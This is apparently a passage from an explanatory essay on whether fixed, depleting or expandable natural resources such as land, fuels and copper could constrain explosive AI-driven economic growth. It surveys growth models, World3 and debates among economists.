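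Who consumes the extra output also matters. If the population doubles, along with its farms, houses and machines, output doubles and nobody is richer. Digital workers don't eat or need houses, so if they raise output fiftyfold, the same number of people must each consume fifty times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that this kind of growth is harder because it may require better goods, not just more of the same. They accept that this requirement would make explosive growth significantly more difficult if AI fails to speed up research. But they argue that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without new technology, if resources allowed it. In their view, resource limits constrain growth no more when each person consumes more than when there are more people.

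The footprint data suggest that the limits are less strict. Doubling the number of people who live the same way doubles material use, but people with twice the income use only about 40% more, according to Requena-i-Mora and Brockington's estimate for all countries. Extrapolating the estimate to people 51 times as rich, far beyond the data, gives seven to nine times the material use. Some luxuries can't spread to everyone, though, such as the wealthiest residents' large gardens and their sea views, which require coastline that investment can't produce.

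### The post-growth case

Post-growth economists think that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply this position to AI. They argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that growth brings heavy use of energy and materials, so explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. They expect the scale of economic activity to outweigh any resource savings that AI makes possible. Their remedies include legal caps on energy and material use, "compute budgets" that limit how much computation AI may use, and taxes high enough that resource-intensive AI is used only where its benefits justify the damage.

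Some critics go further and doubt that growth can continue at all. *Decoupling in the IPCC AR6 WGIII* (Parrique, 2022) quotes Ward and colleagues (2016), who conclude that GDP growth "ultimately cannot be decoupled" from growth in material and energy use. It also quotes Hickel and Kallis (2020), who find no empirical evidence that the world as a whole can achieve absolute decoupling from resource use.

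Mainstream economists reply that past resource use reflects past prices. Natural resources account for less than 5% of world income, so most firms have had little reason to economise on them. If materials became expensive, designers would use less, and governments could raise prices by taxing the damage that extraction and pollution cause. The International Resource Panel estimates that sweeping policy changes could cut the projected growth in resource use by a third while the economy keeps growing.

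Resource use would still rise in that case, so the estimate doesn't satisfy post-growth economists. The historical record favors their side, since no one has shown a large economy growing fast for decades while its material footprint shrank. But O'Neill and colleagues mainly argue that explosive growth would be harmful, which doesn't show that it is physically impossible. Their caps would constrain it directly, because a binding cap turns an expandable resource into a fixed input. Output could then grow only as fast as producers found ways to get more from the same amount.

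## How do economists model a resource whose quantity is fixed?

Farmland was the first fixed input that economists studied. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always catch up with the food supply. Dalgaard, in *Limits to Growth?*, reduces the argument to two assumptions: the quantity of land never changes, so each extra worker adds less food than the one before, and better-fed people raise more children.

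Suppose a population stays level when each person has 10 sacks of grain a year. If farmers drain a marsh and double their land, everyone has more than 10 sacks for a while. More children survive, and the population grows until it has doubled and each person is back to 10 sacks. In this model, long-run income per person depends only on how strongly births respond to income.

In 1817, David Ricardo explained who gains when land is scarce. Suppose a year's work yields 10 tonnes of wheat on a field by the river and 6 tonnes on the hill, where there is land to spare. Nobody will pay to farm the hill, but a farmer will pay up to 4 tonnes a year for the river field. If a growing population pushes farmers onto moorland that yields only 4 tonnes, the river field's rent rises to 6 tonnes and the hill starts to earn 2, although neither owner has done anything. Economists call such income "resource rent",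 meaning what an owner receives for a natural resource beyond the cost of extracting or improving it. Ricardo expected rising rents to reduce profits until investors stopped adding capital.

Malthus assumed that births rise with income. This stopped being true once richer families began to have fewer children, so modern models keep land fixed but assume that population grows at a rate that doesn't depend on income.

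### Growth with a fixed amount of land

Take a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution is one, and add land, X:

Y = A · K^α · X^κ · L^(1−α−κ)

The exponents are the inputs' shares of income: α for capital, κ for land, and the rest for labour. In a function of this form, the growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology plus each input's growth rate multiplied by its share. Land doesn't grow, so it contributes nothing. If the workforce grows at the rate n,

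g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1 − α − κ)·n

People invest a roughly constant part of their output, so in the long run capital grows at the same rate as output. Replacing g_K with g_Y and subtracting n gives the growth of output per person:

g = (g_A − κn) / (1 − α)

Dividing by 1 − α makes growth faster than technological progress alone, because better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again. The term κn is the effect of fixed land. When the population doubles, each person has half as much land. With a land share of 5%, that lowers output per person by about 3.4%, before any change in the amount of capital. If population is constant, fixed land doesn't slow growth.

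Output per person keeps growing as long as g_A is greater than κn. Dalgaard, who derives the same condition for technology that makes only labour more productive, calls it a neo-Malthusian result, because technological progress may not be enough to sustain growth if the population keeps expanding. How close an economy is to that point depends mainly on land's share of income. In a farming society where land earns a third of all income and technology improves by 0.1% a year, population growth of 0.3% a year would cancel the improvement. With a land share of 5% and technology improving by 1.5% a year, the population would have to grow by 30% a year, which is impossible for humans but might be possible for a workforce of machines.

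Unlike in Malthus's model, doubling the land makes everyone permanently richer, because births no longer respond to income. The gain is about 5% if land's share of income is 5% and capital's is 30%.

### A stock that runs down

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who wanted to rebuild the theory of production on physics, complained in *Comments on the Papers by Daly and Stiglitz* (1979) that his colleagues had modelled land while neglecting minerals. He argued that land in Ricardo's sense raises no question of how to divide a resource between generations, because farming doesn't use it up. Oil does raise that question, because each barrel people burn is unavailable to their descendants.

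The standard account of how owners use up such a stock comes from a 1931 article by Harold Hotelling. If the interest rate is 5%, someone who could earn a rent of $100 by selling a tonne of ore from the ground today could invest the money and have $105 next year. Waiting makes sense only if the rent will be at least $105 by then. If owners expect less, they sell now, and today's price falls until waiting is just as attractive. If they expect more, they hold the ore back and today's price rises. The market settles only when the rent rises at the rate of interest, which is Hotelling's rule.

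The price buyers pay rises more slowly than the rent because it also covers the cost of extraction. If a tonne costs $80 to mine and earns a rent of $20, the price is $100. After 14 years at 5% interest, the rent has doubled to $40, but if the mining cost hasn't changed, the price is only $120. Rising prices lead buyers to use less and look for alternatives well before the stock is gone.

Hotelling's rule describes what owners do, which may not be fair to later generations. Georgescu-Roegen compared the market for minerals to an auction of the *Mona Lisa* at which only two neighbours may bid. If one hates Renaissance paintings, the other gets the picture for a few dollars. People who will need oil in 2200 likewise can't bid for it now. Joseph Stiglitz, one of the economists he criticised, argued that a chain of owners solves the problem because each expects to sell to the next. Georgescu-Roegen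 replied that hardly anyone plans more than about thirty years ahead.

They also disagreed about how much a society should discount the future, meaning how much less weight it gives to later wellbeing. In the chapter that Georgescu-Roegen was answering, Stiglitz showed that, under one common assumption about the value of consumption, it is best to use 3% of the remaining stock each year if the discount rate is three percentage points above population growth. Georgescu-Roegen thought humanity should not discount at all because, unlike a person, it does not expect to die. But spreading a finite stock evenly over endless time leaves nothing for any year. He suggested minimising future regrets instead, which in practice meant burning fossil fuels more slowly.

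Whatever the reason for the pace of extraction, its effect on growth is easy to calculate. Suppose people use a fraction s of the remaining stock every year. The stock never quite runs out, but the amount they take from it shrinks at the rate s. In the growth equation, an input that stayed constant now falls, and with γ as the resource's share of income the result is

g = (g_A − γ(n + s)) / (1 − α)

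Groth's *Natural resources and economic growth* (2015) derives this formula and calls the loss, γ(n + s)/(1 − α), a drag on growth. The table uses technological progress of 1.5% a year, population growth of 1% a year and a capital share of 0.3.

| Natural resource in the model | Its share of income | Part of the stock used each year | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.14% |
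| Fixed land | 5% | none | 2.07% |
| Depleting stock | 5% | 1% | 2.00% |
| Depleting stock | 5% | 5% | 1.71% |
| Depleting stock | 20% | 1% | 1.57% |

These values are illustrative, not measured. In the third row, the growth drag is 0.14 percentage points, which lowers growth to 2.00% a year. After a century, people are 7.2 times as rich as at the start, instead of the 8.3 times they would be without the drag.

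That number is small, but the economy's use of the resource changes greatly. By the end of the century, yearly use has fallen by 63% while total output has grown almost twentyfold. The formula therefore assumes that each tonne can support more than fifty times as much output as before.

It also treats technological progress as independent of population. Groth notes that if more people produce more ideas, population growth may speed up growth per person instead of slowing it.

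### Can consumption last as the stock dwindles?

Both formulas assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. The question of what happens at other values became urgent after 1972, when *The Limits to Growth* warned that the world economy might collapse within a century. According to Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, Robert Solow, whose growth model most economists used, wrote that he had been "suckered into reading" the book. Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, noted that economists had once worried about land in the same way. The nineteenth-century predictions of doom had been wrong, and Stiglitz asked whether only their timing was off or they had left out something fundamental.

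In 1974, Solow, Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal all published analyses of whether consumption per person could stay level for ever while the use of a resource shrank towards zero.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource is above one, capital can replace the resource completely, so some output remains even when the stock is gone. Solow regarded this case as trivial because a resource that people can do without poses no problem.

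If the elasticity is below one and technology does not improve, consumption must eventually fall to zero. However much capital people add, they can get only a limited amount of output from each tonne of the resource. If that limit were $10,000 and the Earth held a billion tonnes, total future output would be at most $10 trillion, so people could not produce any fixed positive amount per year forever.

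When the elasticity of substitution between the resource and other inputs is exactly one, output is zero without the resource, but output per tonne has no ceiling. Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, showed that constant consumption is possible in this case if capital's share of income is larger than the resource's share. He assumed a constant population, unchanging technology and machines that never wear out.

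The reason follows from a rule that Solow noticed and John Hartwick later generalised, which is to invest all the resource rent in new capital and consume the rest of output. Output then stays constant, so the rent does too, and the capital stock grows by the same amount every year. With a capital share of 0.3 and a resource share of 0.05, doubling the capital stock cuts the resource use needed to keep output constant to 1/64 of its initial level. Tripling the capital stock cuts it to 1/729, and quadrupling cuts it to 1/4,096. These fractions shrink so fast that the total amount ever used is finite, and a large enough stock can supply it. If the two shares were equal, resource use would fall only to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Total use would then grow without limit, so any fixed stock would run out.

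Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) stress that Solow's result breaks down if machines decay at a constant rate, as real ones roughly do. Population growth also undermines it. Technological progress can offset both effects. Stiglitz found that consumption per person can be sustained if the population grows more slowly than g_A/γ, which is 30% a year with the values in the table.

Technological progress can sustain an economy even when the elasticity is below one, provided that it makes each tonne of the resource go further. Groth gives the example of coal. Generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took nearly seven pounds of it in 1900 and less than one pound by the 1960s, an improvement of about 3% a year. The requirement is strictest when nothing can replace the resource. Dalgaard models energy this way and finds that output per person grows only if energy efficiency improves faster than the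 energy supply per person shrinks. If the supply falls by 1% a year and the population rises by 1%, efficiency has to improve by about 2% a year to keep output per person from falling. World energy use per unit of output has lately been falling at nearly that rate.

Dasgupta and Heal modeled a sudden breakthrough instead of gradual progress. Researchers may discover a lasting source of energy that makes the old resource unnecessary, but nobody knows when. Such a substitute is called a backstop technology. It costs more than the resource did at first, but its supply is practically unlimited, so it caps the resource's price.

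The result therefore depends on an elasticity whose value economists have not established. Solow and Stiglitz relied on estimates above one, according to Couix, while Groth cites a review that found the evidence on capital and energy inconclusive. Stiglitz conceded that the elasticity might fall as a resource becomes scarcer, which data from a time of plenty can't rule out. The resource's low share of income doesn't establish the elasticity either. Groth points out that even with a low elasticity, the share may not rise if resource-saving technology has improved fast enough.

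### World3, a model without prices

*The Limits to Growth* used a very different kind of model, called World3. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for a study of the world's long-term problems commissioned by the Club of Rome. World3 simulates population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100 (Turner, 2008, *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*). These parts affect one another through feedback loops, often after long delays. Pollution, for example, may take decades to reduce harvests.

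World3 combines all minerals and fuels into a single stock. The team started with enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use and also tried ten times as much. Because use keeps growing, the larger stock doesn't last ten times as long. At 4% growth a year, the first stock lasts about 60 years and the larger one about 120.

Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until about half the stock is gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter remains. That leaves only 40% of capital to make everything else, including replacements for machines that wear out. Industry can therefore shrink before the stock is exhausted, because it can no longer replace its machines as fast as they wear out.

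World3 includes higher extraction costs but no prices, so owners don't hold back ore in the hope of selling it for more later, and manufacturers don't switch materials when one becomes expensive. The modellers could add recycling or cleaner technology only as outside assumptions. Solow and Stiglitz also started with a fixed stock, but they reached more hopeful conclusions because capital and technology can replace the resource without limit in their models.

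In the standard run, which continued the trends of 1900 to 1970, growth lasted into the early twenty-first century and collapse followed around mid-century. In another run, the team made resources practically unlimited, recycled 75% of materials, cut pollution per unit of production to a quarter and doubled farm yields. Collapse still came, but later in the century. Only a run that also held population and industrial output steady avoided it. The book didn't predict that resources would run out by 2000, though many people believe it did.

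Turner compared three of the runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best overall. Actual food per person was within about 5% of the standard run. Population was also close, partly because birth and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model and the errors cancelled out. The run with comprehensive technology overstated services per person by 35% or more. The standard run was still in its growth phase in 2000, so the match is good evidence about that phase but very weak evidence about the later collapse.

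Later comparisons have the same weakness. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with four scenarios, two of which fitted about equally well, according to *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025). One has twice the original resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other adds rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. Because the data fit both scenarios, we can't use them to determine which outcome to expect.

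Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's parameters to match the historical record more closely. Their version still overshoots and collapses within about a decade, although most peaks are higher and come a few years later. They did not change the assumptions that produce the collapse.

The model may soon face a real test. In the original standard run, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to the commentary *Limits to Growth was right about collapse*. World GDP was still growing by about 3% in 2025. A downturn in the next few years would support the model only if costly extraction or pollution caused it, since a financial crisis or a war could produce the same decline.

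Guliyeva and colleagues have also adapted World3 to computing. They let a share of industrial output go to AI, calculated the resulting carbon emissions and electronic waste, and added these to the model's pollution. Compared with the standard run, pollution peaks later and 4% higher, and in 2100 it is 45% higher. The increase follows from the set-up, because AI in this version pollutes but doesn't raise productivity, use up minerals or save any. They present the model as a proof of concept, and it can't be used to judge whether resources would limit an economy that AI had made more productive.

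### Can capital replace matter and energy without limit?

Solow's result for an elasticity of one requires output per tonne of material to rise for ever. With enough capital, the model allows any quantity of goods to be made from as little material as one likes. Georgescu-Roegen called this a "conjuring trick". He argued that labour and capital are agents that turn materials into something else. A better saw can reduce the wood wasted in making a table, but the table still requires some wood.

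Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, revived the objection in 1997. Couix quotes Daly's comparison with baking, in which Solow's cook could make a cake a thousand times bigger from the same flour and eggs by stirring faster and using larger bowls. Daly argued that matter is conserved, so the cake can't weigh more than its ingredients. His paper appeared in a special issue of *Ecological Economics*. Costanza (1997) explains in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* that the journal saw the paper as almost a direct challenge and offered Solow and Stiglitz the chance to respond.

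*Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz* (Stiglitz, 1997) replied that economists measure output by the value of its services, not by its weight. For example, a drinks can holds as much as it used to but contains far less aluminium, and a modern calculator weighing a few ounces does the work of heavy machines. Capital can replace scarce materials because more precise machines waste less of them, although the machines also contain materials, preferably abundant ones. Stiglitz added that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, and that nobody took seriously what they implied about an infinite future.

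Solow's answer was similar. He thought the law of entropy, by which useful energy degrades into useless heat, had no practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly objected that it has everyday consequences, since nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice.

As Couix points out, the machines in Solow's model are made from output that the resource has already helped to produce, so the model does count the material that goes into them. Georgescu-Roegen's argument that building ever more capital would itself exhaust the resource therefore fails.

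The argument from energy is stronger where it applies. A pound of coal releases about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so no power station could generate a kilowatt-hour from less than about 0.3 pounds. The twentieth century's sevenfold improvement in efficiency therefore can't happen again. But this limit applies only to electricity made by burning coal, and solar panels need none. Georgescu-Roegen extended the efficiency limit of heat engines to technology in general, and Couix finds no adequate argument for that step.

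The dispute arises partly because the two sides measure output differently. Daly is plainly right if output means kilograms of cake, but if it means value, no law of physics limits how many dollars of value a tonne of material can provide. Some ecological economists accept this. Robert Ayres, who took part in the 1997 debate, agreed that every service has a material base but denied that a given amount of material can provide only a limited amount of service, since people can reuse, repair and recycle it. Still, every physical good needs some material. Once engineers have reduced that amount as far as they can, value per tonne keeps rising only if the goods get better or buyers switch to lighter ones.

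Couix concludes that neither side proved its case, because nobody has worked out how much economic value a given quantity of matter and energy can support. Groth, who teaches the 1974 model, partly agrees with the critics, accepting that a resource stops being useful below some minimum amount and that an economy must therefore do without non-renewable resources in the very long run.

Over Stiglitz's 50 to 60 years, the assumption is demanding but not absurd. In the example with 2.00% growth, each tonne has to support about eleven times as much output after 60 years, somewhat more than the sevenfold gain that power stations achieved with coal over a similar period. The assumption is harder to defend if the economy grows faster. Total output in the example grows about sixfold in 60 years. At 30% a year, it would grow that much in just under seven years, and engineers would have to find most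 of the same savings in that time.

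## How do economists model a resource whose supply can be expanded?

The Solow and Stiglitz models and World3 all start from a resource stock of known size. For most minerals, nobody knows the size of the stock, and companies keep enlarging the part they can use. Many economists therefore treat a mineral more like a manufactured good, whose supply depends on how much people spend to produce it.

### Reserves and geological resources

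Reserves are the known part of a mineral deposit that companies can extract profitably at today's prices and with today's technology. Suppose it costs $50 to dig up and process a tonne of rock, and copper sells for $10,000 a tonne. Rock with an ore grade of 1% (the percentage of the wanted metal in it) holds $100 worth of copper, so it counts as a reserve. Rock with a grade of 0.4% holds only $40 worth, so it doesn't count. If better machinery cuts the cost to $30, the poorer rock becomes a reserve, although nothing in the ground has changed. A fall in the copper price could have the opposite effect.

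Geological resources include all the mineral thought to exist in potentially extractable form, even if it is undiscovered or too costly to extract today. *Copper* (Flanagan 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, puts the world's copper reserves at 980 million tonnes. Geological resources total about 5 billion tonnes, with 1.5 billion in identified deposits and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

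Mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, so reserves of about 980 million tonnes would last 43 years at that rate. But reserves can grow even as they are mined. *Solving a puzzle*, by Howard, Schwerhoff and Stuermer, gives copper reserves of about 800 million tonnes, a US government figure from 2018. Mines have produced roughly 170 million tonnes since then, yet reserves have risen by about 180 million tonnes. Exploration, cheaper extraction, higher prices and revised estimates must therefore have added around 350 million tonnes.

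Companies have little reason to look much further ahead. At 5% interest, $100 of profit in 50 years is worth about $9 today, which may not pay for the drilling needed to prove the ore is there. Reserve figures also depend on the reporting standard. Flanagan lists 100 million tonnes for Australia, but only 27 million meet the standard that Australian mining companies use in their reports.

### What does it mean to run out?

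In *Our mental models of mineral depletion*, Tilton (2019) contrasts two views of scarcity. People who hold the fixed-stock view start from the fact that the Earth is finite. They estimate how much of a mineral is left and divide by yearly use to get the number of years until it runs out.

On the opportunity-cost view, the limit is what people must give up to get another tonne, such as the labour, machinery and energy that could have produced something else. Economists usually measure this by the inflation-adjusted price. Depletion pushes the price up as miners move to poorer, deeper or more remote deposits, while better technology pushes it down. Nobody ever extracts the last tonne, because buyers stop buying long before that. If copper cost ten times as much, plumbers would use plastic pipes and power companies would use aluminium cables, and only the most valuable uses of copper would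 remain.

If people simply use up a fixed stock, there may be little sign of trouble until it is nearly gone. But if extraction costs rise, people can see scarcity coming years in advance, and the higher costs encourage them to explore, recycle and invent. The resource owners in Hotelling's model would also raise prices in advance, but only if they knew roughly how much was left.

Which minerals seem most at risk also depends on the view. Zinc looks vulnerable on the fixed-stock view because its reserves are small compared with yearly use. On the opportunity-cost view, Tilton is more concerned about metals such as indium and the rare earths, which miners now get cheaply as by-products. If demand outgrew that supply, companies would have to mine them as main products at a much higher cost. Lithium is less of a concern because seawater contains an almost unlimited amount, and extracting it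 would not cost much more than the current price.

Tilton prefers the opportunity-cost view, partly because estimates of the supposedly fixed stock keep changing. The US Geological Survey's estimate of copper resources rose from 2.3 billion tonnes in 2000 to 5.6 billion tonnes within two decades, although the later figure seems to include copper already mined. But he accepts that prices are an imperfect measure. They leave out pollution that nobody pays for, they respond to wars and cartels, and their past trends need not continue. The last problem is the most serious for explosive growth, because no price record covers an economy whose demand for metal doubles every few years.

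### Simon and Adelman on effort and knowledge

The economist Julian Simon argued that people want materials only for what they do. Telephone calls once travelled through copper wire, and many now travel through glass optical fibre, so counting copper deposits in 1950 could not have shown the maximum number of calls. Simon considered human ingenuity the resource that ultimately matters. He thought that a shortage raises prices, high prices lead people to search for solutions, and the solutions usually leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened.

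Morris Adelman, an oil economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared reserves to the goods on a shop's shelves. A shop with three days' supply of bread isn't about to run out, because it keeps ordering more. One of his examples was the Kern River oil field in California, which had an estimated 54 million barrels left in 1942. Over the next 44 years, companies pumped 736 million barrels from it and still had reserves of 970 million at the end. The oil had been there all along, but producers had learned to extract it, notably by injecting steam to make it flow.

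Adelman concluded that the total amount of a mineral in the ground has no economic importance. Companies invest in adding to reserves only as long as buyers will pay the cost of doing so, and they leave the rest in the ground.

These arguments explain why dividing reserves by yearly use has so often given false alarms, but they don't show that the cost of new supply will stay low. That depends on whether knowledge improves faster than deposits get worse, and Adelman described mineral supply as a contest between the two.

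### A ceiling on the price

The simplest way to model an expandable supply is to add a backstop technology, the costly but practically unlimited substitute that Dasgupta and Heal had in mind. William Nordhaus used one in a 1973 study of how the world should use up its fuels. His backstop was the breeder reactor, which turns common uranium into usable fuel.

A backstop, meaning an unlimited substitute at a fixed price, caps the rent in Hotelling's model. The ore in the earlier example costs $80 a tonne to mine and sells for $100, so its owner earns a rent of $20. If buyers can get a substitute for $160, the rent can never exceed $80. At 5% interest, the rent takes about 28 years to rise from $20 to $80, and then buyers switch. If the stock will instead last 100 years, today's rent is only about 60 cents, the present value of $80 in 100 years, and today's price is barely above the cost of mining.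 A low rent can therefore mean that scarcity is far off, and not only that owners are short-sighted.

Once buyers have switched, the resource no longer slows growth, because investors can build as many backstop plants as they need. The higher price is a one-off loss, after which growth can continue at its old rate. If a resource takes 5% of income and its price rises by 60%, buying the same amount costs another 3% of income. Faster growth brings the switch forward but doesn't raise the price ceiling, provided the backstop doesn't itself depend on something scarce; solar panels, for instance, need land and copper.

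### Better mining opens poorer ore

Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2015), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, model a supply that expands a little at a time. They start from geology. Rock that is poor in a metal is so much more common than rich ore that it holds more of the metal in total. They approximate this by assuming that the quantity of metal at each grade O is δ/O, where δ is higher for more abundant metals. Adding up all the ore from pure metal down to the lowest grade that miners can work, O*, gives

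S = −δ · ln O*

where S is all the metal that has ever counted as reserves. Each halving of the workable grade then adds the same tonnage. Moving from 4% ore to 2% yields as much metal as moving from 1% to 0.5%.

Technology works in the other direction. If N measures how many extraction technologies people have invented, the lowest workable grade is

O* = e^(−μN)

where μ is the effect of each invention. Every new technology lowers the workable grade by the same percentage, so the absolute improvements get smaller and smaller. Putting the two equations together gives S = δμN. The declining returns to invention and the increasing amounts of metal in poorer ore cancel out exactly, and each invention opens the same tonnage as the one before.

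The price therefore stays constant too. If it costs $1 billion to invent and build a new extraction technology, and this opens up 100,000 tonnes of metal, the metal costs $10,000 a tonne whether the ore is rich or poor. A technology in this model works only for ore of a particular grade and is useless once that ore is gone, so mining companies have to keep inventing. If the economy grows by 3% a year, the number of inventions they make each year must also grow by 3%. But the model has none of the growth drag found in fixed-stock models.

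History fits the general pattern. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 20% some 5,000 years ago to below 1% today. Oil companies have moved from easily pumped pools to oil trapped in shale. Howard and colleagues cite an estimate that such unconventional deposits hold 4.5 trillion barrels, three times as much as conventional ones.

However, the exact cancellation is an assumption. Schwerhoff and Stuermer acknowledge that if the extra metal in poorer ore doesn't make up for the declining returns to invention, prices rise and growth slows. They also leave out the energy used in mining. Halving the ore grade doubles the rock miners must dig and crush for each tonne of metal, so energy use per tonne rises unless machinery improves. Decker (2019), in a discussion also titled *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, points out that metals and fuels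 have followed different paths. The world's use of minerals per unit of output has also fallen since about 1950, whereas in the model it stays constant.

Explosive growth would test the formula more severely. If one doubling of the economy halves the ore grade, the next doubling halves it twice and the one after that four times. Those seven halvings would take miners from 1% ore almost to ordinary rock, which averages about 0.006% copper. The formula breaks down at that point because ordinary rock makes up nearly the whole crust, so the grade can't fall much further. Copper supply would then depend on whether anyone can afford to extract copper from ordinary rock.

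### Skinner's barrier

The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that as ore grades fell, the cost of scarce metals would at some point jump rather than rise smoothly. In today's copper ore, most of the copper sits in separate grains of sulphide minerals. Miners crush the rock, float off the grains and discard the rest, so they spend energy on melting and refining only a small part of what they dig up. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside silicate minerals, which make up most of the crust. Because there are no copper grains to separate, a refinery would have to break down the rock itself.

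Skinner called this change the mineralogical barrier and placed it at a grade of about 0.1% for copper. Below that grade, the energy needed to produce each tonne would be many times higher. Schwerhoff and Stuermer estimate that the whole crust holds about 1.5 million billion tonnes of copper. The 5 billion tonnes of geological resources are about three-millionths of that, so if Skinner is right, nearly all the Earth's copper is below the barrier.

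At a grade of 0.006%, a tonne of copper is spread through about 17,000 tonnes of rock. If digging and crushing cost $10 per tonne of rock, those steps alone would cost roughly $170,000 per tonne of copper, before separating out the metal. Copper sold for about $9,700 a tonne in London in 2025. Most buyers would switch to something else long before the price reached $170,000.

The barrier may not exist in this form. Schwerhoff and Stuermer cite a study by Michael Gerst of 200 years of data on copper deposits, which could neither confirm nor refute it. In their own model, an unexpected break of this kind would move the economy from one steady growth path to another. Skinner expected people to respond to the barrier by relying more on iron, aluminium and other metals that make up a large part of ordinary rock, a shift he called a second iron age. If so, the barrier would make some metals very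 expensive but would not stop production in general.

### How long would the copper last?

The table shows how long each stock of copper would last if mining started at 23 million tonnes a year and nobody recycled copper or found a substitute.

| Stock of copper | Constant use | Use grows 3% a year | Use grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves, 980 million tonnes | 43 years | 28 years | 10 years |
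| Geological resources, 5 billion tonnes | 217 years | 68 years | 16 years |
| The whole crust, 1.5 million billion tonnes | 66 million years | 490 years | 64 years |

If copper use stayed constant, geological resources would last 174 years longer than reserves. If use grew by 30% a year, having five times as much copper would add only six years. Even the copper in the entire crust, which nobody could extract, would last less than a lifetime at that growth rate.

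Copper use might grow more slowly than output. In the past, the use of materials in general rose by 73% with each doubling of output. If copper followed that pattern, its use would grow by about 23% a year in an economy growing by 30% a year. Reserves would then last between 11 and 12 years, and geological resources would last 19 years.

If copper use kept pace with output, the economy would be about 14 times its present size when the reserves ran out and 67 times when the geological resources ran out. The table leaves out every response to a rising price, and Simon and Adelman thought those responses mattered most.

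### Recycling and substitution

In a fast-growing economy, even perfect recycling can supply only a small part of the copper people need, because today's scrap comes from the much smaller production of the past. Suppose copper goods last 20 years and recyclers recover all the metal in them. If copper use grows by 3% a year, old goods supply 55% of current needs. If it grows by 30% a year, they supply 0.5%. For servers and other equipment that lasts only five years, the share at 30% growth would be 27%.

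Current recycling rates can also overstate how much mining recycling replaces. Scrap provides about 30% of the US copper supply, according to Flanagan, but more than four-fifths of that scrap is factory offcuts. Copper from worn-out products makes up only about 5% of the supply. Recycling offcuts avoids waste but doesn't replace much mining, because factories bought that metal only recently. Recycling would matter far more once growth slowed, because metal recovered from the huge stock already in use could then meet most needs.

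Substitution can do more. Copper has substitutes in car radiators (aluminium) and heat exchangers (steel or titanium), as well as in cables and pipes. A one-time halving of the copper in every product would make the reserves last only about two and a half years longer at 30% growth. But if manufacturers met all the growth in demand with other materials, copper use would stay level and the reserves would last 43 years.

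The obvious replacement for copper is aluminium, which is about 1,300 times as abundant in the crust. Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity, so switching would ease the metal shortage but use more energy. How far people can economise on energy is therefore important too.

### Scarcity directs invention

Replacing a scarce input is hard at short notice but gets easier once engineers have time to redesign the things that use it. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson built a model around this difference in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (2019) and estimated it from US data on oil, coal and gas since 1949.

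Suppose an economy spends 3% of its income on fuel and the price of fuel doubles. If the elasticity of substitution is one, people halve their use and the share stays at 3%. If they can't replace the fuel at all, the share rises to nearly 6%. In American data, the share followed the price very closely. Hassler and colleagues estimate that the elasticity within a year is 0.05 by one method and 0.005 by another, so energy and machinery can barely substitute for each other in the short run.

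They infer that over longer periods, however, scarcity redirected research towards saving fuel. They calculate that energy-saving technology improved by only 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973, when fuel was cheap, but by 2.5% a year after the 1973 oil shock. Technology that saves labour and capital improved more slowly after the shock than before it.

In the model, the total amount of research is fixed, so improving one kind of technology slows the other. Raising energy efficiency by an extra 1% means forgoing an estimated 0.07% gain in the efficiency of labour and capital. If energy took 20% of income, the energy savings would raise output by about 0.2% and the forgone gain would lower it by about 0.06%, so researchers would switch to work on saving energy. Energy's share would fall as efficiency improved, and researchers would stop switching when it reached about 7%, where the gain equals the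 loss.

On this long-run path, fuel use falls by 1.5% a year, energy efficiency rises by 3.5% and consumption grows by 1.94%. Another way of estimating the trade-off gives an energy share of about 14%. If research didn't respond to scarcity and energy efficiency improved too slowly, energy's share would climb towards 100%. The published version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), confirms that consumption can keep growing even if energy prices rise for ever. The stock of fuel is fixed in this model, but people can get more work from each unit.

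Casey, in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, shows that the usual Cobb–Douglas function, in which users can easily replace energy, overstates how much an energy tax reduces energy use. Energy saving may also come late. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, use a world version of the model and find that fuel use can rise for a long time before it falls. While machines are scarce and fuel is plentiful, each new machine adds to fuel use and there is little reason to economise. An economy rapidly building robots could start in the same position.

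Economists cannot observe energy-saving technology directly, so they choose an elasticity and then infer the technology from prices and quantities. Their estimates are sensitive to that choice. Using international data, *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) reports that changing the elasticity from 0.444 to 0.02 can reverse the direction of the measured change.

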